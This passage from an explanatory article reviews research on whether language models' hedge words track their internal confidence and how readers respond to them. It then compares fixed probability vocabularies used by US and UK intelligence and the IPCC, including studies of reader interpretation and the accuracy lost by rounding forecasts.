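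Their measure, marker internal confidence, is the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker on a given set of questions. To measure a sentence's internal confidence, the researchers drew 20 more answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one contradicted the sentence. An answer that neither agreed nor disagreed counted as half a contradiction. If 16 answers agree, two contradict and two do neither, the sentence's internal confidence is 0.85.

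The researchers applied this to 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families, on 11 datasets that included obscure facts, science exams and common sense. They asked the models to convey their uncertainty with at most one marker per sentence. They kept only markers that appeared at least ten times, and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

The same word went with very different levels of confidence on different questions. These are some of the averages for Qwen3 32B.

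| Word | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard short facts) | MMLU (many academic subjects) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Qwen's confidence was higher when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about obscure facts. The type of question would therefore be a better guide to its confidence than the hedge word.

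Two of Liu and Cohan's metrics measure this instability across all the models. The first uses a marker's average confidence on one part of a dataset to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset. The error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. The second makes the same prediction for a different dataset, and the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

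Another metric measures how much a model's average confidence varies from one marker to another within a dataset. It is the standard deviation of those averages divided by their mean, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Low values mean that the model uses different markers at similar levels of confidence. The researchers report that confidence in individual answers generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so the low values are unlikely to result from the model being equally sure of everything.

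Larger models used uncertainty words more consistently but didn't distinguish more clearly between them. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the error on new datasets halved from 0.26 to 0.13, while the spread between markers fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The spread also fell in all four models that were told they had excellent awareness of their own confidence.

As with VOCAL, the difficulty of the questions affects the results. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's internal confidence and the model's accuracy across datasets was above 0.6. These models tended to be more confident when they used the same word on datasets where they made fewer mistakes. This can make their confidence look well matched to correctness overall, even if the choice between "probably" and "possibly" gives a reader little information about any single answer.

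### Hedging at all, or choosing the right hedge

A model's markers might keep the same order of confidence even if their exact levels shift. To test this, Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by internal confidence on every dataset and compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the order is always the same and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For most models, the rankings seemed to agree well until the researchers removed the unhedged sentences.

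| Model | Agreement with unhedged sentences included | Agreement between hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, and the other, Qwen3 1.7B, barely changed.

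Removing a single marker can have this much effect because the lists are short. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and the rank correlation between their order on one dataset and their order on another is 0. If unhedged sentences come first on both datasets, adding them to the lists raises the correlation to 0.5, entirely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging.

For most of these models, whether they hedge at all is the most dependable signal of their internal confidence. A reader can make some use of that, but can't assume that a model is surer of an answer marked "probably" than of one marked "possibly". The order of Gemini 3 Flash's hedges by internal confidence on one set of questions barely predicted their order on another.

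This seems to conflict with *Don't Pick a Winner*, where the choice of phrase was informative but the absence of one was not. However, the models in that study were given a confidence level for each note, while those in Liu and Cohan's study had to judge their own confidence and choose words for it. *Don't Pick a Winner* also measured correctness instead of internal confidence.

### Is repeating an answer the same as being confident?

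All of Liu and Cohan's results depend on treating consistency as confidence, but there are good reasons to doubt that the two are the same.

One problem is that a model can be consistently unsure. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3 32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the method gave this sentence an internal confidence of 1.00. If the model expressed the same doubt in every repeat, nothing would contradict the sentence. The score would then measure how consistently the model doubts the claim, but a reader would take it for confidence that the claim is true. Some hedges that match the model's confidence could therefore look mismatched.

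A model could also appear more confident simply by being less specific. If it answers the same question repeatedly, few of its answers will contradict "it was written in the nineteenth century", but any other date will contradict "it was written in 1847".

The estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost everything it writes would look fully confident. Liu and Cohan used a temperature of 1 for most models and the developer's recommended settings for Qwen3. They list the effect of temperature as a question for further work.

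Twenty repeats also leave some random error. If a model's answers agree with a sentence 80% of the time and contradict it otherwise, an estimate of that rate from 20 answers will be off by about 7 percentage points, or 0.07, on average. That could account for much of the error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a single dataset, so the models may use their words more consistently than they appear to. Random error can't explain why Qwen's "likely" corresponded to an average of 0.57 on one dataset and 0.96 on another, because it mostly cancels out when averaged over many sentences.

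The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge consistency, and in a check on 300 examples, its judgments matched human ones 98% of the time. This makes it unlikely that misread answers caused the results, but it doesn't show that consistency measures confidence.

The best argument for resampling is that it helps predict which claims are true. *Don't Pick a Winner* gives the example of a model's notes about Richard Dawkins. A note that his doctoral adviser was Tinbergen appeared in all six runs, while a false note about Tinbergen's adviser appeared in only one. When the researchers dropped the five extra runs, the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 3 to 4 points.

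That study used repetition as one clue among several, including the model's own check of each note. The model's check alone separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65, while the trained program that combined all the clues reached 0.82 to 0.84. If several signals each capture internal confidence imperfectly, a mismatch between a hedge and one of them is weak evidence that the hedge is wrong. Liu and Cohan's findings would be more convincing if a second measure, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its words, showed the same instability.

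## What readers do when a model hedges

A hedge that makes a reader doubt an answer is useful if the answer is wrong and harmful if it is right. Experiments therefore need to compare how often readers accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. If hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 50% while acceptance of right answers stays at 80%, readers are telling the two apart. If both fall to 50%, readers just trust the model less.

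### A puzzle with a hidden board

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle to make this comparison. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. An AI model, the Worker, can't see the target but has 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker places one and reports back. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise, the Worker may pick the wrong one. The Helper can't see the board, so they can learn of the mistake only from the Worker's message.

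A group of 210 people in the UK read recordings of real games between people and GPT-4.1 from the Helper's point of view. For each move, participants rated how likely the piece was to be the intended one and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose to accept the move, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves.

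| Version | What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Described | The original message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Hedged | The described message, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Visible board | The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |
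| Self-hedged | The described message, with a hedge where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. GPT-4.1 often described its piece vaguely or just repeated the Helper's words, so its message sounded much the same either way.

Hedging accounts for only about half of the fall in acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%. The precise descriptions alone lowered acceptance to 57%, because a Helper who wanted a clockwise spiral could see that a counter-clockwise one was wrong. Adding the hedges lowered it to 36%.

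The evidence for that second step is weaker. The fall from 57% to 36% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves grew from 21.5 to 37.3 points, which was significant only under the more lenient of two corrections for multiple tests. Neither the improvement in people's ratings nor the small drop in acceptance of right moves was significant.

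People who saw the hedges also made decisions about as well as people who saw the board, with no significant difference on any measure. But each group had only about 42 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

These hedges were much better than any real chatbot's. The researchers knew which moves were wrong and put all 36 hedges on wrong ones.

### When the model's own uncertainty places the hedges

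The self-hedged version was a more realistic test. The researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added the same hedge as before when the model spread its probabilities widely across the pieces.

This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, but about 64% of all moves in the study were wrong, so a hedge was barely a sign of error. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study.

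Participants could not have known this, and the hedges lowered their acceptance of right moves at least as much as of wrong ones. On the 13 hedged right moves, acceptance fell from 87% in the described version to 49%. On the 29 hedged wrong moves, it fell from 57% to 41%. On wrong moves without a hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%.

Poelitz and colleagues report the large fall from 87% to 49% without a significance test. The fall in acceptance of wrong moves with a hedge was not significant (*p* = 0.22), nor was the overall fall in acceptance of right moves (*p* = 0.09). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 11.5 points smaller than with descriptions alone, a difference that was also not significant (*p* = 0.14).

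The gap was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with the model's own hedges than with the perfectly placed ones. The study is therefore good evidence that the placement of hedges matters, but only suggestive evidence that badly placed hedges are worse than none.

We can also combine the acceptance rates into one figure, the share of good decisions, where a good decision is accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. People made good decisions on about 43% of moves with the original messages, 56% with descriptions, 67% with perfectly placed hedges and 54% with the model's own hedges. But someone who accepted nothing would have scored 64%, because that share of the Worker's moves was wrong. With an AI this unreliable, people can score well through general distrust alone, so the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves is the better measure of judgment.

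Participants also only said what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the recorded game. In a live game, asking for an explanation might have settled the matter.

### Random hedges that still improved answers

An earlier experiment found that hedges can help even if they carry no information about which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight.

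In two of those groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
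| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved people's own answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects in the same direction. Poelitz and colleagues cite this study as showing that hedges reduce acceptance without improving accuracy, but in its main comparison, first-person hedges did improve accuracy. They may have meant the results within the first-person group, where accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%).

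The hedges helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were also less likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer. The AI was wrong half the time and people usually accepted its answers, so almost any reason to check was useful. Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI.

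First-person hedges may also have made people doubt the answers without hedges. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. People in the first-person group were also less keen to use the system, and one complained that it was too non-committal to trust.

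Of the 186 people who saw the random hedges, 102 thought the AI hedged because it had trouble with that particular question, such as conflicting information it had found. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability or sound more human.

### What people infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually give an answer with an explanation, and people judge the answer partly by how the explanation sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these judgments with the models' own confidence. The 301 participants read models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

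The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

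A second experiment varied the wording of the hedge and the length of the explanation. People trusted answers that began "I am not sure" much less than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am sure" the most. Longer explanations also increased their trust, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence, which is not a meaningful difference. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore reduce the doubt the hedge raises.

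Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

This was a simulation, because each participant had also seen many mismatched hedges. The researchers also chose questions that covered the full range of confidence. That probably made the matched wording more useful than it would be in ordinary conversation, where a model's confidence is high for most answers.

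The matched wording improved people's estimates but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the AI. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. The people in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web, so an expression of doubt was more useful to them.

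Hedges based on the model's confidence most likely helped here but not in the puzzle because of the quality of that confidence. On the moves that people judged in the puzzle study, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, which is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found. Hedges that closely followed a signal of that quality could help readers, but models' unprompted hedges are often much less informative.

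### Scores, highlights and real conversations

A more recent study used the same kind of medical questions as Kim and colleagues and found no gain in accuracy from displaying uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people answers from GPT-4o mini. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. People answered 66% of questions correctly without any of these displays and 62 to 65% with them.

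Two of the displays had unwelcome effects. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People clicked on the sources for only 32% of answers when they saw the diagram, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help.

This study doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because none of its displays was a sentence such as "I'm not sure". The scores also came from the model itself, which often makes them overconfident. The study does show that readers can rely on a display of uncertainty instead of being encouraged by it to check the answer.

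In everyday use, the link between hedges and checking is weak. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in about 98,000 real conversations with chatbots. Users disputed the chatbot's answer or asked it to support what it had written in 29% of the 368,644 replies to a checkable answer.

The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers with uncertainty wording than after other answers, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users normally asked for support 10 times for every 100 answers they accepted, they would ask 11 times for every 100 after a hedge. In technical help conversations, uncertainty wording was associated with more checking but less disputing.

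These are correlations, and chatbots may hedge more on the questions that users would have checked anyway. The data also don't show whether the answers were right or whether users checked them elsewhere. But the effect is small enough to suggest that most users don't change what they do when a chatbot hedges.

### What this implies for hedging everything

Kim and colleagues' random hedges are the closest of these to blanket hedging, because they were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Their results allow an estimate of when such hedges do more good than harm.

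| Type of hedge | Loss in accuracy when the AI was right | Gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 3.0 points (92.2% to 89.2%) | 8.4 points (43.6% to 52.0%) |
| Impersonal | 11.7 points (94.8% to 83.1%) | 15.2 points (32.8% to 48.0%) |

If the AI is right on a share *p* of questions, a random impersonal hedge helps on balance when:

15.2 × (1 − *p*) > 11.7 × *p*, which works out as *p* < 57%

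The limit for first-person hedges is about 74%. Both limits are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to a more accurate AI. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time is well above both, so hedging its answers at random would probably make its users slightly less accurate. Random hedges helped in the experiment because the AI was very inaccurate and people trusted it heavily.

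The experiment also can't show how people respond to a hedge on every answer, because half of the AI's answers were plain.

Even a cautious developer with a fairly good signal may end up with a model that hedges almost everything. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce the rate to 5%. If it hedged those answers instead, readers could rely on the unhedged ones, but most of its right answers would carry a hedge. The experiments suggest that many readers would then doubt correct answers.

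Hedges can also affect how people see the plain answers. In the puzzle study, plain messages sounded less confident to people who had also seen perfectly placed hedges, although in theory a chatbot that hedges when it is unsure should seem more reliable when it doesn't hedge. On average, these people rated the confidence of plain messages about wrong moves at 70 out of 100, compared with 85 for the same messages in the described version. They also accepted 37% of those moves, down from 51%. The drop helped because the moves were wrong, but it looks more like general wariness than a better understanding of the hedges.

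### Learning what a chatbot's hedges are worth

Researchers still know little about whether people would learn to ignore a chatbot that hedges too much. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for navigation, warns that constant hedging may erode trust in reliable answers and calls the right frequency an open problem. Most experiments last a single session, which is too short to show what happens after months of use. The median participant spent about 20 minutes on Kim and colleagues' eight questions, and the median time in the puzzle study was 24 minutes.

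The closest experiment to one that varies how often a chatbot hedges varied how often it refused to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 responses from a chatbot that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. People didn't rate the answers as more accurate when the chatbot sometimes refused than when it always answered. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

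Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. People may also dislike hedged answers, though less than refusals. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people playing a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice with extra hedges or expressions of confidence. Users may therefore abandon a chatbot that hedges constantly before they learn how to interpret it.

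People can quickly learn to interpret a model's confidence under the right conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour had more dots in an animation, with its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether each guess was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

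One version of the AI was underconfident. It typically gave about 50% confidence when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Out of 50 guesses, people correctly judged 62% of the first ten and 88% of the last ten. They did nearly as well with an overconfident version. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people still hadn't learned the pattern by the end.

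The underconfident AI resembles a chatbot that hedges everything but uses weaker words for its doubtful answers. The result suggests that readers could learn to correct for this kind of hedging. It doesn't show what they would do if every answer had the same hedge, because the confidence in this experiment was always highly informative. Someone who interpreted it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

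Real hedges would be much harder to learn from. At the rates in Sadi and colleagues' study, only about nine of 50 answers would include a hedge. Chance alone would typically shift the share of wrong answers among those nine by about 16 percentage points, while the true difference in that share between hedged and unhedged answers was 24 points. Few users check as many as 50 answers, and even one who did could easily miss the pattern.

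People may also stop noticing hedges without working out how accurate they are. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, cites research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they were repeated, and calls for longer trials in everyday use. To find out whether the same happens with hedges, researchers would have to vary how often a chatbot hedges correct answers over weeks of use, then test whether people still react when it hedges wrong ones.

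## What fixed vocabularies achieve in human organisations

In 1961, US military chiefs privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouraging and approved the Bay of Pigs landing. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show the harm that vague wording can do. Several organisations now try to prevent such misreadings with a fixed vocabulary, a short published list of probability words, each tied to a numerical range.

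### Three official lists

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government describes in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a likelihood scale, explained in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

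| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick (approximate) | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40 to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
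| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95 to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

The American ranges meet, so every probability from 1 to 99% has a word, and a few on the boundaries have two. The British ranges have gaps between them, which rarely matter to an analyst who thinks in steps of five percentage points, except at 50%, which has no word. The British list also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of modified "possible" that Kent banned.

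The IPCC's ranges are nested. An outcome with a 95% chance is "very likely", but it also falls within the range for "likely", which runs to 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so "likely" should usually mean less than 90%. Wintle and colleagues point out that readers of the IPCC's table can't easily tell whether "likely" ends at 90% or at 100%.

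The three lists also define some of the same words differently. An 85% chance is "very likely" to a US analyst but only "likely" to an IPCC author. Kent had the same problem with the photo-interpreters. A published list solves it only for readers who know which list the writer used.

ODNI offers a second set of words for the same probability ranges, such as "probable" for "likely" and "remote" for "almost no chance". It strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets, and anyone who mixes them must note that the terms mean the same thing. Otherwise a reader might reasonably look for a difference between "likely" and "probable".

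The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also uses the yardstick to discourage sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which let analysts hint at a judgment without making one. The IPCC instead asks its writers to give a numerical range or a full probability distribution when they know enough to do so. They may also state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts, which is a small safeguard against hedge inflation.

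### Rating the evidence separately

Suppose two analysts each give a government a 70% chance of falling within a year. One has read hundreds of reports from different sources, and the other has a single informant. The second analyst's estimate could change completely tomorrow. All three organisations therefore let writers rate their confidence in the basis for a judgment separately from its probability.

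British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities. Authors should normally use a likelihood word only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't need to state the confidence level. They also mustn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

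ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This avoids puzzles such as "we have low confidence that an attack is very likely", but it doesn't stop people from using one in place of the other. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It came with a list of 14 probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker.

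Confidence levels are also hard to combine. Kantor and colleagues imagine a security team that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, both with "middle" confidence. The team could become more worried because two people reported the attack, or less worried because neither was sure. The researchers found no clear answer, and the experts they interviewed had no established practice for reporting confidence.

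### Readers who don't open the table

A list is mainly meant to make readers understand a word as the writer meant it. Wintle and colleagues tested whether the list in Directive 203 does this with 924 people, about half of them Australian. The participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

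The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%. Ranges that didn't meet got a negative score.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
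|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word and a link to the list | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with its range on hovering over it | 40% | 65% |
| The word followed by its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people with a link opened the list, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among those who opened it, the overlap was only 44%.

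The numbers in brackets also didn't change what the words meant to people. After the eight statements, participants said what each word meant to them personally. Those who had just seen the official ranges gave much the same best estimates as those who had not. Readers apparently used the numbers while they could see them and then went back to their own meanings. This suggests that a reader won't learn a list just by seeing it a few times.

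### Words, numbers or both

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested whether the words add anything if people rely on the numbers. They studied 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, using NATO's five-term intelligence list, which defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40% and "likely" as 60 to 90%.

Participants saw the list and then read an analyst's forecast that it was likely (or unlikely) that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in some versions, die. The forecast gave the word, the numerical range or both, and participants estimated the probability the analyst meant. The figures below are for participants who saw the full list with its numbers, except for the last row, which Mandel and Irwin don't clearly limit to that group.

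| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with NATO's range | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates inside NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Best estimates of 49 to 51% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Numbers alone did as well as words and numbers together. With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. Some of the people who saw only words may have been unable to turn them into numbers. About one in nine of them gave an estimate of 50% with no range around it, which was very rare when the forecast included numbers.

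The problem may be less severe outside this experiment. The forecast mentioned half of the civilians and no other number, which could have led some people to answer 50%. In Wintle and colleagues' study, which used several real statements, the average best estimate was 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely".

Removing the numbers from the list made little difference. People who saw only the five words in order had an average overlap of 33%, compared with 40% for those who also saw the ranges, and their best estimates were not significantly further off. Just over half of the people who had the full list chose to look at it again before answering. Looking again helped those whose forecast gave only the word, but they still did worse than people whose forecast included the numbers.

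The measures in both studies favour printed numbers. Someone who has just read "60% to 90%" can score 100% by repeating it, so the gain shows mainly that people noticed the range and believed it. The gain is still real, because a reader who repeats the writer's range has understood it. Neither study tested whether printed ranges help people make better decisions.

### The IPCC's readers in 17 languages

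The IPCC prints its list in its reports, but most readers interpret its words quite differently. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group could consult the list, and the other saw the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table shows how often their estimates agreed with the IPCC's definitions.

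| Word | List available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as about 70%. Printing the range made interpretations more similar across languages and roughly doubled agreement on the two extreme words, but more than half of the estimates still fell outside the official range.

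Agreement was much lower than for Directive 203, perhaps partly because of the nested ranges. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that readers' estimates are less drawn towards 50% when a list gives both ends of a range ("66–100%") than when it gives only one ("greater than 66%"). People also have strong opinions about climate change. In earlier US surveys, their readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about the subject, and a definition in brackets can't do much to change how someone reads a term if they think the authors are exaggerating.

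### Changing the definitions to suit the readers

Budescu proposes changing the IPCC's definitions as well as printing the numbers. He and his colleagues asked people what the four words meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to set new boundaries between the words. About 40% of British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and more extreme than in ordinary usage.

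He also recommends ranges that don't overlap, and would let authors narrow them when they know more. If "likely" covered 60 to 85% by default, an author with good evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

A wide range is easier to agree with than a narrow one, but readers learn less from it. If the IPCC defined "likely" as anything from 0 to 100%, every reader would agree with the definition but learn nothing from the word. An organisation that widens "very likely" to match ordinary usage therefore needs another way to mark the findings it is surest of, such as a stronger word or a number.

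A fixed vocabulary also needs writers to use it. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of uncertainty phrases, don't use all the phrases on the official lists, and may give some of them different meanings. UK government standards allow for this by asking analysts to explain any probability wording that isn't on the yardstick.

### What rounding costs

A list with only a few categories also loses detail. If an analyst thinks an event has a 78% chance and Directive 203 allows only "likely", the reader can't tell 78% from 56%. Defenders of verbal lists reply that nobody can forecast world politics precisely enough for that detail to be real.

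Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, so that under Directive 203's categories both 56% and 78% became 67.5%. Then they measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

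The researchers tried four sets of categories: those of Directive 203; seven equal categories; three equal categories for low, moderate and high confidence; and two categories for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. The percentages are average increases in the Brier score.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203 | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
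|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy when detail was removed from their forecasts, so that detail evidently carried information. Even the untrained forecasters lost some accuracy under every list.

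The largest percentages overstate the loss because they are averages of the percentage changes on individual questions. On an easy question, a good forecaster's score is so close to zero that a tiny change is a huge percentage. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 97% raises the score to 0.0009, a 125% increase that would rarely matter. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 1.7% for Directive 203, 10% for seven equal categories, 55% for three and 142% for two.

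The first few categories improve a forecaster's accuracy much more than later ones do. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster rounds it to *m*, the midpoint of its category, the rounding adds (*p* − *m*)² to the expected Brier score. If the probabilities are spread evenly across a category of width *w*, this averages *w*²/12. Rounding to two equal categories therefore adds 0.021 to the score, and rounding to three adds 0.009. Rounding to seven adds less than 0.002, so using more than seven can't lower the score much when forecasts are evenly spread.

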